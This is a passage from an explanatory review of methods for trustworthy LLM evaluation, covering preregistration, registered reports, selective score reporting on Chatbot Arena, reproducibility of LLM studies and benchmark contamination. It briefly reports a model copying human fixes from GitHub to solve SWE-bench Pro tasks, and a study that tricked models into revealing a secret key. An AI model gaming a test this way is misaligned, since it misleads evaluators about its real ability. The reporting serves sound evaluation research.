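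Hofman and colleagues tried the form on six PhD students, who had 90 minutes to predict depression in teenagers from survey answers. One student registered a plan to replace missing answers with the average and kept to it, despite later preferring the most common answer. When asked what they would do if the test score were disappointing, three of the six students described steps that would reuse the test data. The study had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether the form makes results more accurate.

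The two stages suit a team that builds a scaffold. It could develop the scaffold on 100 tasks, register it, and only then run it on the other 400. However, the question about access to test data becomes harder to answer, because a researcher may know that she has never run her agent on those 400 tasks but cannot know whether a closed model saw them in training.

Hofman and colleagues expect standard benchmarks to leave researchers fewer choices than open-ended prediction problems do, and Vaccaro says the same of traditional machine-learning benchmarks. Agent benchmarks are less restrictive. Their tasks and tests are fixed, but the evaluator still chooses the prompt, the scaffold and the limits on each attempt. Changing the scaffold alone made a tenfold difference to GPT-4's score.

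### Registering for the next model

Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose a final test on a model that does not yet exist. The researcher finalizes the procedure using current models and registers it with a rule for which future models qualify. She then runs it on the first qualifying model released afterwards, so she cannot have tuned her prompts to that model.

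Thomas and colleagues had in mind studies that use an LLM to label data. They tested the idea on two tasks with nothing to find. In one, models judged whether 100 peer reviews from 2020 were written by a person or by AI. Public chatbots did not exist then, so the correct share of AI reviews was presumably zero. In the other, models read 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and picked the day with fewer calories. Nobody had tried to change the diets, and the second day had fewer calories about half the time.

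Thomas and colleagues then took the role of a researcher who wants to find many AI-written reviews, or a diet that works. They ran 11 configurations on 20 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. These differed in wording, worked examples, sampling settings and the number of items per prompt. A manipulation counted as successful if the model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written, or picked the second day in at least 53% of the pairs.

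Some of the successes were quite arbitrary. Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled none of the reviews as AI-written when it received them one at a time, but up to 13% when it received them in batches of ten. The next model released, Gemini 3.1 Pro, labelled none in the same basic batch configuration.

Of the 23 manipulations that worked on the review task, 17 (73.9%) failed on the next model, as did 32 of 44 (72.7%) on the food task. Thomas and colleagues also simulated a more cunning researcher, who registers whichever configuration worked best on the latest model or most often in the past. At least 60% of the manipulations chosen this way still failed.

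They also followed their own advice and registered the experiment on 25 March 2026, six days before the first eligible model, Grok 4.20, came out. Seven manipulations had worked on GPT-5.4, the model released just before the registration, and six of them failed on Grok 4.20. They disclose in a footnote that GPT-5.4 was not on the registered list of pilot models. Five manipulations had worked on GPT-5.3, which came out two days before GPT-5.4, and all five failed on Grok 4.20, so the departure from the plan does not affect the conclusion. But the evidence is weak, because even if the seven cases were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate would run from about 49% to 97%.

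Most of the manipulations were also very weak. With 100 pairs of diaries, the second day has to come out lower in 59% of them to be statistically significant, and only 2 of the 44 successes on the food task reached that level. The others were small fluctuations, which tend not to repeat. In the published results for the food task, configurations that had passed the 53% threshold on one model passed it on the next 27% of the time, compared with 24% for configurations that had not passed it. On the review task the two figures were 26% and 10%, so some of the bias carried over to the next model.

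Two of the configurations should have behaved identically. Both used the same prompt at a temperature of zero, and one also restricted the model to its most probable tokens, which makes no difference if the temperature is actually zero. On the food task, manipulations carried over in 5 of 7 cases with the restriction and in 0 of 5 without it. Chance evidently played a large part in which manipulations carried over.

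The protocol therefore seems to work largely because it forces the researcher to measure again after committing to a procedure. New diaries might have given similar protection on the food task, but Thomas and colleagues did not test this. Waiting for a newer model would not be enough alone, because four of the six models released after the registration could still be manipulated by at least one configuration. A researcher who registered on a random day during the study period would have waited a median of only 10.3 days for the next eligible model.

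To check that the safeguard did not hide real effects, Thomas and colleagues also resampled the diaries until the second day really was lower in 55% to 95% of the pairs. The next model detected these effects about as often as a repeat with the same model did.

### Would this work for code benchmarks?

In the food task, the effect is in the diaries, and any competent model should find it. A result about coding agents also depends on the model. Suppose a researcher adds a component that reminds the agent to run the existing tests, and the score rises by 4 points. If the next model runs the tests without a reminder, the gain will disappear, even though the original result was correct. When a registered result fails on the next model, the researcher may have found it by searching, or the models may differ. A success is easier to interpret because it supports the claim that the component helps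 more than one model.

Some claims do not fit the protocol. If a company states that its new model solves 80% of a benchmark, testing a later model cannot show whether that claim is true. Developers and outside testers with early access can also use a model before its release, so a rule based on release dates would not stop them from searching.

The next model may also have trained on the benchmark, since its training data are usually more recent and may contain fixes and discussions that were absent from older models' training data. This contamination can hide a real difference between scaffolds. If the model has memorised 40% of the tasks and solves those equally well with either scaffold, a true gain of 5 points shrinks to 3, and an evaluator would need almost three times as many runs to detect it.

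A new model does not remove the advantage of a prompt that happens to suit the 500 tasks, either. Thomas and colleagues used the same reviews and diaries throughout, so their experiment does not measure this problem. The evaluator needs new tasks as well as a new model to address it.

### A registration for two coding agents

Suppose a team has built scaffold B by adding a checking step to scaffold A, and believes that B solves more issues. The two agents will use the same model. The plan could look like this:

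| Item | What the team registers |
|---|---|
| Claim | With the same model, scaffold B solves more newly reported Python issues than scaffold A. |
| Model rule | The first general-purpose model that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google releases to the public after the registration date, at no more than a stated price per token. Small and specialised versions do not count. If two appear on the same day, the team uses the one listed first on a named service. |
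| Scaffold version | The exact saved version of each scaffold, with all prompts, the same limits on steps and tokens, and the model's default temperature. |
| Task list | The first 300 issues, in date order, from 40 named projects. The human fix must enter the project after the registration date and make at least one failing test pass. |
| Exclusions | A task is dropped if its human fix fails its own tests in any of three trial runs, or if the fix is older than the model's stated training cutoff. The team checks this before either agent attempts the task. |
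| Number of runs | Five attempts per task with each scaffold, in alternating order. If the service fails, the team repeats the attempt once, and a second failure counts as unsolved. Attempts that reach a limit also count as unsolved. |
| Primary measure | Pass@1 for B minus pass@1 for A, compared task by task, with a 95% confidence interval that allows for similar tasks within a project. The claim succeeds if the whole interval is above zero. |
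| Withdrawal | If the developer withdraws or replaces the model after at least three complete runs of each scaffold, the team analyses the complete runs. Otherwise it starts again with the next eligible model and publishes the partial results. |
| Development history | The team tried 14 versions of the checking step on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with two models. |

The model rule follows Thomas and colleagues' advice that an outsider should be able to decide whether any new release qualifies. Without a price limit, the team might have to use a model it could not afford. If two models tied and the rule did not say which to use, the team could try both and keep the better result.

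The task rule deals with contamination and with prompts that happen to suit old tasks. A model released a few weeks after the registration will normally have finished training before the fixes used as tasks exist. However, the team must wait longer to collect enough tasks. SWE-bench kept only about 2.5% of the pull requests it started from, and at that rate the team would need about 12,000 new pull requests to find 300 tasks. The wait also gives the developer more time to withdraw the model, which is why the plan needs a rule for that. Alternating the scaffolds helps if the developer changes the model without notice, because the change then affects both about equally.

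Five runs are a compromise between statistical power and cost. If attempts vary as much as they typically did in Bjarnason and colleagues' SWE-bench experiments, and the benefit of the checking step varies between tasks with a standard deviation of about 14 points, the comparison has 80% power to detect a gain of about 4 points. Its power is somewhat lower if tasks from the same project behave alike. The 3,000 attempts it needs would cost about $1,300 at a dollar per million tokens, if they are as long on average as those in the experiments.

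The team could still cheat by running the whole comparison three times and publishing the best result, or by registering several plans and reporting one. Registering several plans is riskier because AsPredicted blocks nearly identical registrations and OSF eventually makes every registration public. An outside group could prevent selective reporting of repeated runs by running the registered scaffolds itself. This is easier than in psychology because the plan includes the program itself, so the outside group doesn't have to interpret a written description of the method.

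### Is it worth the trouble for exploratory work?

Much research on language models begins without a hypothesis. Søgaard and colleagues cite a 2019 study of a multilingual model that found knowledge transferred between languages, even those with different scripts, and that transfer worked best between languages with similar structures. The sceptic in their dialogue asks how the researchers could have predicted which of these patterns would matter. He also worries that if preregistration becomes a badge of honour, supervisors will steer students towards safe questions.

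The defender replies that exploratory work does not need to be registered. Vaccaro likewise asks researchers only to label it as exploratory, and argues that a surprising result becomes more credible when a registered follow-up confirms it. This answers the objection as long as reviewers do not treat exploratory work as inferior.

Søgaard and colleagues would require preregistration only where a false result could do serious harm, as with legal or medical software. They argue that other errors in the field do little harm, because researchers work quickly and openly and can soon correct each other. That argument was more convincing for small models that anyone could download. Nobody can repeat a published comparison that relies on a closed model its developer has since withdrawn, and an agent benchmark can cost thousands of dollars to run. The team in the example could still do most of its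 work unregistered, trying any number of checking steps on old tasks and registering only the comparison it intends to report as its main result.

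## Could journals accept LLM evaluations before the results are known?

Suppose the team in the last example follows its registered plan and finds that scaffold B is no better than scaffold A. A journal can still reject the paper as uninteresting. Preregistration limits what researchers do with their data, but editors and referees see the results before they decide what to publish. Publication bias can therefore persist even when every team keeps to its plan.

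In a registered report, the journal decides whether to publish a study before the results are known. At Stage 1, the researchers submit their question, methods and planned analysis, and referees can ask for changes. If the referees approve, the journal promises to publish the study whatever the results, which is called in-principle acceptance. The researchers then collect their data. At Stage 2, referees check whether the researchers followed the plan, but a failed hypothesis is not grounds for rejection.

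Bell and Kampman recommended the format for machine learning in 2021, partly because early criticism is valuable when experiments need a lot of computing power. At Stage 1, a referee could tell the team that three runs per scaffold are too few to detect a 1-point gain, before the team has paid for any runs.

### Do registered reports contain fewer positive results?

*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers that tested hypotheses. The result for the first hypothesis in each article was positive in 96% of the ordinary papers but in only 44% of the registered reports.

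Chance cannot explain a gap this large, but the two groups may have tested different kinds of hypotheses. Researchers who expect a null result gain the most from guaranteed publication, so they may bring their riskier ideas to this format. Many early registered reports were also replications, which often fail. The editorial *Registered Reports* describes how the guest editors of one collection asked in 2013 for proposals to repeat published studies in social psychology.

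Replications alone probably do not account for the gap. Suppose 40 of the 71 registered reports were replications and 36% of them succeeded, as in the Open Science Collaboration's project. About 54% of the other 31 would then have had positive results, still far below 96%.

The 96% is also suspicious on its own, since without selection it would require near-perfect power and hypotheses that are almost always true. A rate of 44% would be expected without selection if power were 80% and about half the hypotheses were true. The comparison is therefore good evidence of bias in ordinary papers, but it doesn't show how much of the 52-point gap is due to the format itself. Scheel and colleagues are also cautious, calling reduced bias a "plausible factor".

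### Registered reports in software engineering

Software engineering researchers have used registered reports since 2020, when the Mining Software Repositories conference (MSR) opened a track for them. Ernst and Baldassarre (2023), in *Registered reports in software engineering*, explain that a conference handles Stage 1 and the journal *Empirical Software Engineering* handles Stage 2. Two other conferences, ICSME and ESEM, later opened their own tracks.

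The promise of publication has become weaker. ESEIW 2023's *ESEM Registered Reports* stated that if authors follow their plan or justify departures from it, "the study is published". MSR 2027's *Call for Registered Reports* says only that such a study is "likely to be published". Negative results are welcome there, but the paper must offer some insight beyond the failure, such as why the method did not work.

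Exploratory studies have had even less protection. MSR 2026's *Call for Registered Reports* reserved in-principle acceptance for studies that test a fixed hypothesis. Its example of an exploratory study was one that proposed a new deep-learning method for predicting faults in code. The organisers argued that they could not accept such a study in advance because nobody yet knew whether the method would beat a traditional one. But waiting for that result brings back the bias that registered reports are meant to remove.

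MSR 2027 now allows in-principle acceptance for exploratory studies with a very detailed plan, provided the findings are good enough to suggest hypotheses for later work. Some plans receive only "continuity acceptance", which gives the authors feedback and a chance to present the plan. The finished paper then goes through ordinary review. A team still redesigning its scaffold would probably fall into the exploratory category, so it would do better to submit only the final comparison between A and B.

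Few studies have completed both stages. According to Ernst and Baldassarre's table, the three conferences had given in-principle acceptance to 31 plans by late 2022, and 6 of these had become published articles. The journal's collection, *Special Issue on Registered Reports*, had grown to at least 23 articles by 2025. Nobody seems to have counted how many concern LLMs. Four registered reports on the programme of ESEIW 2025, the week of meetings that includes ESEM, all dealt with generative AI. Their subjects included gender differences in how people use code generation tools and biometric measurements of programmers working with AI. None of the four titles describes an evaluation on a code benchmark.

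Researchers are also working on a standard form for the plans. *Towards an OSF-based Registered Report Template for Software Engineering Controlled Experiments* (Bett, Baldassare and colleagues, 2026) compares the templates on the Open Science Framework, a public registry, with 37 reporting guidelines. One template matched many of the guidelines, but none covered them all. The guidelines do not mention model versions, prompts or repeated runs, so a team evaluating LLMs would have to add these from a list such as the one by Baltes and colleagues.

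### Letting anyone carry out the plan

*On the Abolition of the "ICSE Paper"* (Massacci and Mbaka, 2026) proposes replacing the ordinary research papers at ICSE, a leading software engineering conference, with two kinds of paper. In the first year, researchers would submit a "Registered Proposal" containing a new idea and a detailed plan for testing it. The following year, anyone could carry out an accepted plan and submit a shorter "Results Report". Massacci and Mbaka say it would then be too late for referees to change the method, and that the chair should remove any who want to.

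In existing registered reports, only the team that wrote the plan can take it to Stage 2. Massacci and Mbaka want other teams involved because inventors have a stake in the outcome. They are "willing to bet money" that most results will disappoint when someone else does the testing. Their evidence that the field needs this is thin, since it is mainly 53 comments they picked by keyword from a community survey. But studies of vulnerability detection by Risse and colleagues, which they also cite, show that a whole group of researchers can build on a faulty test for years.

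The proposal suits coding agents well because the plan can include the scaffold, so another team only has to run it. Several teams could test the same scaffold with different models, which would show whether any gain depends on a particular model.

However, Massacci and Mbaka doubt that Results Reports need in-principle acceptance. Without it, referees could again favour positive results. If ten teams test a useless component, one may well find a significant difference by luck, and the conference would mislead readers if it accepted only that report. It would have to publish every report that followed the plan, or at least list them all. It is also unclear who would spend $1,300 on testing another team's idea.

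### Can review keep up with new models?

Authors had to submit their plans to MSR 2027 by 20 November 2026 and will receive a decision 76 days later, on 4 February 2027. Review can be faster. ESEIW 2026 allowed five weeks between the first plan and the revised one (*Important Dates*). At MSR, the finished paper is due by 30 September 2027, and the journal then reviews it. In practice the process can take much longer. Of the ten plans that conferences accepted in 2020, only five had become published articles by late 2022, according to Ernst and Baldassarre's figures, although the pandemic delayed some studies.

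Models change much faster than this. In the study by Thomas and colleagues, the typical wait for the next eligible model was about ten days. A plan that names one current model may be out of date before the referees approve it, and the developer may withdraw the model before the team finishes. The team would then have to depart from its plan. Ernst and Baldassarre report that referees have sometimes accepted the reasons for a departure and have sometimes sent the paper back to ordinary review. The team could lose its guarantee of publication through no fault of its own.

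A plan can avoid this by naming a class of models instead, as the team's registration does. The class can be defined as models released after the day of in-principle acceptance. Slow review then does less harm, because the team has not yet chosen the model.

Referees have to judge whether the experiment will be informative without knowing how strong the model will be. If the new model solves 97% of the tasks with scaffold A, scaffold B cannot improve the score by more than 3 points. MSR 2027 asks for quality checks that do not depend on the outcome, which could solve this problem. For instance, the plan could say that if the model solves more than 85% of the tasks with scaffold A in a trial run, the team will switch to a harder set that the referees have already approved. The trial would not reveal whether B is better than A, so the team could not use it to steer the result.

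Even with such a plan, the article will describe a model that is probably a year old. That matters little if the team is studying whether a checking step helps coding agents, especially if they test several models, but someone deciding which model to buy this month needs newer results. Registered reports can therefore work for research on methods, but they are too slow for the scores that developers publish with a new model.

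### How developers select their scores

A developer can publish favourable results and leave out the rest without going through a journal. Suppose two models are equally good, and each has an even chance of leading on any of ten independent benchmarks. One developer runs all ten and publishes five. If its model leads on at least five of the ten, which happens 62% of the time, the developer can publish a table in which its model leads on every benchmark. If the developer had named five benchmarks in advance, its model would have led on all of them only 3% of the time.

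The developer can also test several versions of a model and publish only the best one's score. The best-documented case comes from Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on people's preferences rather than on code tests. A visitor types a request, receives answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The operator, LMArena, turns the votes into scores. On the usual scale, a model that leads another by 100 points wins about 64% of the contests between them.

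Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined data from 2 million contests and found that some developers had tested many unreleased versions of their models on the site. Between January and March 2025 they counted 27 from Meta, just before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google. They found none from academic laboratories. Developers did not have to publish the scores of versions they chose not to release. The team acknowledges that several of its members work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

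To measure the effect, Singh and colleagues submitted the same Cohere model twice under different names. The two copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. The team also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,097 and 1,059.

LMArena replies in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the gap between the two identical models is within the margin of error. This is correct. The margins were about 20 points either way, and two identical models would differ by 17 points or more about a quarter of the time. But a developer that publishes only the higher score benefits from this luck. With margins that wide, the highest score among 27 identical models would be about 20 points too high on average.

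The two sides disagree more sharply about a simulation. Singh and colleagues estimate in one passage that testing 10 versions gains a developer about 100 points, and in another that testing 20 gains about 50. LMArena objects that the gain depends on how much the simulated versions differ, which the researchers chose arbitrarily. Its own simulation, with identical models and 3,000 votes, gives a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests. *Feedback on Figure 7*, the operators' technical note, adds that picking a better version is different from picking a lucky score. If a developer finds a version that people actually prefer, its higher score is accurate.

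LMArena is right about this distinction, and the lucky part of a score also fades on its site as new votes arrive. On a fixed code benchmark, nothing corrects the published score. If single runs vary by 1.5 points, as they typically did in Bjarnason and colleagues' experiments, the best of 27 equally good versions will look about 3 points better than it is, and the inflated score stays in the release document.

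An accurate score can mislead if it belongs to a different version of a model than the one available to users. The press article *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta* says that Meta's Maverick model reached second place on the leaderboard in April 2025, which puzzled users because the model did not seem that good. Meta had reportedly entered a version tuned for conversation, not the one users could get.

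LMArena also denies that it favoured large companies. It published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024, lets any developer test as many versions as its capacity allows, and helped Cohere test nine in early 2025. Equal access would make the competition fairer without making the scores more accurate. The programmer Simon Willison complained that LMArena's first replies avoided the main issue, which is that developers can hide their weaker results. Readers could also have used the hidden scores to see how often a developer's attempts fail.

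### Who could do the journal's job?

A journal commits to publishing a study before it knows the result. A developer could make a similar commitment by announcing a fixed list of evaluations and reporting all of them for each new model. Readers would then notice if a score were missing. The list would specify the version of each benchmark, the scaffold, the limits on each attempt and the number of runs. Outside experts could review the list once, and the developer could then use it for many releases without delaying any of them for review.

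The developer would sometimes need to change the list. OpenAI had good reasons to drop SWE-bench Verified, given the faulty tests and the contamination. But a developer could give the same reasons after a disappointing score. To rule this out, the developer could announce each change before it tests the next model, and report scores on both the old and the new benchmark for one release.

The list would not stop a developer from choosing among 27 versions by their scores on the listed evaluations. The developer should therefore choose the version first, run the evaluations again and publish only the new scores, along with the number of versions it tried. Similarly, LMArena has promised that if a developer tests more than ten versions at once, the released model's score will count as "provisional" until the model has received 2,000 new votes. This removes most of the luck from the score, but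 it doesn't reveal the scores of the rejected versions, which Singh and colleagues want the site to publish permanently. They also suggest limiting private testing, for example to three versions at a time.

An outside evaluator would be more convincing in the journal's role than a company, which can quietly break a promise that nobody else checks. The evaluator could run the whole list itself and publish every score. But outside evaluators can create problems too. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that models may become too closely adapted to the kinds of questions that are popular on Chatbot Arena. Developers that serve their own models there receive every request users send to those models, and can train on the requests. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena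 points out that an LLM, not people, judged this test, so the leaderboard score might not rise as much.

An evaluator that needs access to unreleased models also has a reason to stay on good terms with the companies it assesses. It could avoid this by testing models only after release, when anyone can pay to use them, but its scores would then come too late for the release document.

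## What does sharing code and data fix, and what does it spoil?

When researchers share their code and data, a reader who doubts a published score can check it without waiting for an outside evaluator. Evidence from the social sciences suggests that sharing makes published numbers much easier to confirm. Sharing benchmarks is more problematic, because developers can train the next model on any public test.

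### What sharing achieves in the social sciences

Miske and colleagues looked for the data behind 600 papers published in 62 journals between 2009 and 2018. They found that data had been made available for 144 papers (24.0%), and they could rebuild the dataset for another 38 from its original source, such as a census. Analysts then repeated the original analysis for 143 papers. They reproduced the published numbers exactly for 53.6% of these and at least approximately for 73.5%, where "approximately" means within 15% of the original effect or within 0.05 of the original p-value. The exact matches amount to about 77 papers, or 13% of the 600.

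Analysts reproduced results exactly far more often when they had the original code. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) reports an exact reproduction rate of 77% for papers with both data and code, compared with 11% for papers whose data the analysts had to rebuild. In their accepted manuscript, where the totals differ slightly, Miske and colleagues put the rate at 43% for papers with data but no code, though this comes from only about 22 papers. Without the code, an analyst has to work out the analysis from the article, and articles often leave out steps.

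Part of this difference may arise because careful researchers are more willing to share. Journals that require sharing offer a better test, because careless authors have to share there too. *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research* (2026) covers 110 articles from 12 journals with such a rule. Independent teams could reproduce the results 85% of the time. These are leading journals, and most employ a data editor who checks the materials, so the rate is probably lower elsewhere. The rules also seem to increase sharing. In these journals, the share of papers with data and code attached rose from 59% in 2014 to about 90% in 2021, and where a journal appointed a data editor, much of the improvement came within a year.

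A failed reproduction does not prove a finding wrong. WesternU's *Can Published Findings Be Reproduced?* lists incomplete documentation, different computing environments and mistakes by the analyst among other possible causes. In *The reliability of replications*, 85 teams tried to reproduce the results of one study on immigration and policy preferences. Even the teams that had the original code confirmed the direction and significance of the results only 95.7% of the time.

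A successful reproduction confirms only that the authors reported their analysis accurately, so the misleading scores on the BigVul benchmark would pass that check.

### Rerunning studies that used language models

Angermeir and colleagues tried to repeat software engineering studies that use LLMs. They started with 78 papers from ICSE 2024 and added seven from the Automated Software Engineering conference that had earned a badge for their artefacts. Of the 85 papers, 69 used OpenAI's models. Only 18 of the 69 came with artefacts that looked complete, and only five of those were complete enough to run.

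The team repeated each of the five studies up to 30 times, with a spending limit of $500 per study, and calculated a range that should contain 95% of runs. They counted an original result as reproduced if it fell inside this range. Two studies were only partly reproducible, and the other three were not reproducible.

The size of the differences is more informative than this count. A result that barely varies between runs has a narrow range, so even a tiny difference counts as a failure. One of the partly reproducible studies tested a program that sorts log messages, and 25 of its 32 results fell inside the range. One of the failures was an original score of 0.857, just below the lowest rerun score of 0.862. The other partly reproducible study tested whether models can detect security flaws. About two thirds of its results passed, but some of the ranges were very wide. For one set-up, precision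 (the share of flagged functions that are vulnerable) varied from 50% to 82% between identical runs, so almost any plausible figure would have passed.

The most worrying failure is a study of a prompting method that adds information about a piece of code to help the model summarise it. In the reruns, the method still helped slightly with Java but did worse than the standard prompt with the other two languages, Python and PHP. Readers who had adopted it for those two languages because of the paper would have got worse summaries.

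Comparing "none of five" with the 53.6% that Miske and colleagues found would be unfair. Their analysts reanalysed old data and usually checked one claim per paper. Angermeir and colleagues had the models produce new output, so their reruns are replications in the SCORE sense, and they counted a study as fully reproduced only if every result passed. The closest social-science figure is the 49.3% of papers that replicated, and even that comes from a more lenient test.

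### A translation score that fell from 80% to 50%

The largest discrepancy was in a study of how well models translate programs between programming languages. The study reported that GPT-4 translated 79.9% of Python programs successfully. Angermeir and colleagues ran the experiment 15 times and got 45.6% to 55.3%. For Go programs, the original figure was 85.5% and the new range was 50.1% to 54.5%. Non-determinism cannot explain gaps this large, since no run got above 56%.

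The original figures may still be correct for the model that produced them. The paper named the model only as GPT-4, and OpenAI has offered more than one version, or snapshot, under that name, so Angermeir and colleagues had to pick one. They also had to build the software that runs the translated programs, because the paper did not come with it. The lower score could therefore come from a different snapshot, a different set-up or a mistake in the original study, and nobody can tell which without knowing which snapshot the original study used.

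Snapshots of the same model can differ a great deal. In *Chasing Shadows*, Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) gave models a secret key, told them not to reveal it, and tried 1,000 times to trick each one. One snapshot of GPT-3.5 Turbo revealed the key in 4.6% of attempts and another in 16.1%. They also repeated a published method for detecting hateful posts. The original paper named its model only as "GPT-4". With three different OpenAI models, the method found between 41% and 82% of the hateful posts. Two of the three have longer names, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4.1, so the ambiguity of "GPT-4" alone would probably cause a smaller spread.

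Saved output would settle much of the translation dispute at little cost. If the original team had kept GPT-4's translations, another team could run the tests on them without using a model. If about 80% still passed, the grading would be sound and the difference would come from the model. If only half passed, the fault would be in the set-up or the original count. Evaluators can likewise regrade 500 saved patches from a coding agent without paying for any tokens.

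### Missing files and misleading badges

Most of the obstacles that Angermeir and colleagues met had nothing to do with language models. Of the 85 papers, 35 came with no code or data, and another 15 came with too little to be useful. Eight used a general term such as "ChatGPT" or "LLM" instead of naming the model, and only 29 gave the temperature.

The 18 papers that had looked promising had similar problems. Six lacked files, such as scripts that the rest of the code needed. Six did not state which versions of other software they relied on, and five had ordinary programming faults, such as file paths that exist only on the author's computer. Five used models that OpenAI had since withdrawn, the one obstacle specific to commercial LLMs. Of the 31 problems that Angermeir and colleagues list, 26 could occur in any study that uses a computer. Authors could catch many of these by running their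 artefact on a clean machine before publishing it.

Conferences already award badges that are supposed to catch incomplete or broken materials. The ACM's "Artifacts Available" badge means that the authors have archived their materials. For the "Artifacts Evaluated – Reusable" badge, reviewers must also find the materials complete, working and well documented. About a year after the conferences, Angermeir and colleagues found that eight papers with the reusable badge, about half of the total, did not meet this standard. Four had incomplete materials, three had materials that did not work, and one had too little documentation. They give the total as 16, but their counts for the two conferences (11 at ICSE and 4 at ASE) add up to 15.

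The reviewers may have missed the problems in these artefacts, or the artefacts may have stopped working as other software changed. A preliminary check suggested that most had not been updated since 2024, which fits both explanations. The ACM lets each conference decide how to review artefacts, so the same badge can follow a thorough test or a quick look. The badge also covers only the materials, and the ACM has a separate one for results that another team has confirmed. Three of the five studies that Angermeir and colleagues managed to run had passed an artefact evaluation, and they could not reproduce two of those three.

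### What authors should report

Evertz and colleagues had 15 researchers read 72 papers on LLMs and security from leading conferences in 2023 and 2024. They looked for nine pitfalls, such as test data that may have leaked into training and inputs too long for the model. Every paper had at least one pitfall, and the authors discussed only 15.7% of the pitfalls in their papers. The most common was not identifying the exact model, which affected 53 papers fully and 9 partly. None of those authors mentioned it as a limitation. This omission explains most of the finding that every paper had a pitfall. A paper can leave out the exact model and still be right, but if a later result differs, nobody can find out why.

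Baltes and colleagues, whose guidelines went through their latest revision in June 2026, set out eight things to report or do. Which of them are requirements and which are only recommendations depends on the type of study. The requirements on model versions, system and prompt design, and limitations match what 105 conference reviewers called essential in a survey by Korn and colleagues. For the team that compares scaffolds A and B, the eight guidelines could mean the following:

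| Guideline | In the comparison of scaffolds A and B |
|---|---|
| Declare how the study uses LLMs | A model writes the patches. If another model helps to grade them, the team mentions that too. |
| Report model versions, configurations and customisations | The exact snapshot, the dates of the runs, the temperature and the token limits |
| Document the system and prompts | The code of both scaffolds, every prompt, the tools and the rule for ending an attempt |
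| Report session traces | A log of every command and reply in all 3,000 attempts |
| Use suitable baselines, benchmarks and metrics | Scaffold A as the baseline, and the difference in pass@1 with a confidence interval |
| Include an open LLM as a baseline | A second comparison with a model that anyone can download |
| Validate outputs against human judgement | Experienced developers review a sample of the patches that passed the tests |
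| State limitations and mitigations | Possible contamination, for example, and what the team did about it |

There is little direct evidence that such reporting makes results easier to reproduce. Angermeir and colleagues looked for a link between reproducibility and practices such as stating the model version, but they had only five studies, too few to show one. The failed reproductions are a better argument for such reporting. If the translation study had named its snapshot, the other team could have tried the same one.

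Session traces are the most useful item for checking a score because they include the patches. They are also the riskiest to publish, since the trace of a successful attempt contains a working answer to the task.

### Why publishing a test damages it

Publishing a benchmark's tasks and solutions can inflate later scores, because developers may collect them along with the rest of the web and train the next model on them, whereas the answers in a psychology dataset stay the same after it is published. Evertz and colleagues found that, for models that detect security flaws, adding 20% of the test data to the training data raised the F1 score by 0.08 to 0.11, and the gain grew almost in proportion to the amount leaked. The contamination formula predicts a similar pattern for a pass rate, because the error c(q − p) is proportional to c, the share of tasks the model has seen.

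An agent with internet access can also look up a public answer during the test. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes a leading model that copied the human fix from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. When the researchers blocked GitHub, the model solved only 237 of those tasks, a loss of 16 percentage points on the 731-task benchmark. Evaluators can prevent such lookups by cutting off the network, but the model can still use answers it learned in training.

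The simplest defence against training on a benchmark is a canary string, a long random string that the benchmark's makers put in every file. Developers can search their training data for the string and delete any document that contains it. If a model can reproduce the string, outsiders have good evidence that it was trained on the files. Adding a canary string takes almost no effort, but it relies on developers to do the filtering, and it fails if somebody copies the tasks without the string.

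Encryption relies less on developers' goodwill. Benchmark makers publish the tasks in a password-protected archive and print the password next to it, so people can open the archive but web crawlers get only unreadable data. One person can undo this by posting an unlocked copy. After its audit of SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI recommended both password protection and strict filtering by canary string.

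Neither measure would have protected SWE-bench, because its answers are in the public code of Django and the other projects. Benchmark makers who want the full benefit of these measures have to write new tasks. Experts wrote 100 new tasks for *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), 76 of which are private. Its makers also compared the tasks with 93 public benchmark datasets to look for overlap. Expert time is expensive, so benchmarks of this kind tend to be small.

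### Keeping tasks private

SWE-bench Pro, which OpenAI recommended in February 2026 as the successor to SWE-bench Verified, uses existing code but keeps most of its tasks secret. Deng, Da and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-Bench Pro*, divided 1,865 tasks into three sets:

- The public set has 731 tasks from 11 open-source projects.
- The held-out set has 858 tasks from 12 similar projects, and its makers keep it private so that they can later check for overfitting to the public set.
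- The commercial set has 276 tasks from the private code of 18 start-ups. Its makers publish scores on it but not the tasks.

The open-source projects all have copyleft licences, which require anyone who distributes a modified version to release it under the same terms. Deng and colleagues expect AI companies to leave such code out of their training data for legal reasons. That expectation does not always hold, since OpenAI's February audit found some signs of contamination on SWE-bench Pro too.

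A held-out set allows a direct test for contamination. If a model does much better on the public tasks than on the held-out ones, it may have seen the public answers. The test needs enough tasks to distinguish a real gap from chance. At scores near 50%, the gap between 731 public and 858 held-out tasks has a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points, so a gap of more than 5 points is unlikely to be chance. With 24 public and 76 held-out tasks, as in *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, the standard error is about 12 points, and the gap would have to reach about 23 points to be as unlikely.

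One set may also be harder than the other. An evaluator can check for this by running an older model that finished training before the public fixes existed. If its scores show the same gap, difficulty is the more likely cause.

The published scores on the commercial set show why this check matters. GPT-5 solved 41.8% of the public tasks and 15.7% of the commercial ones, and Claude Sonnet 4 solved 42.7% and 9.1%. Contamination could cause these drops, but so could unfamiliar and harder code. The limits on each attempt may also have differed, since OpenAI reports that leading models initially scored only 23.3% on the public set. Deng and colleagues attribute the gap to the difficulty of commercial code.

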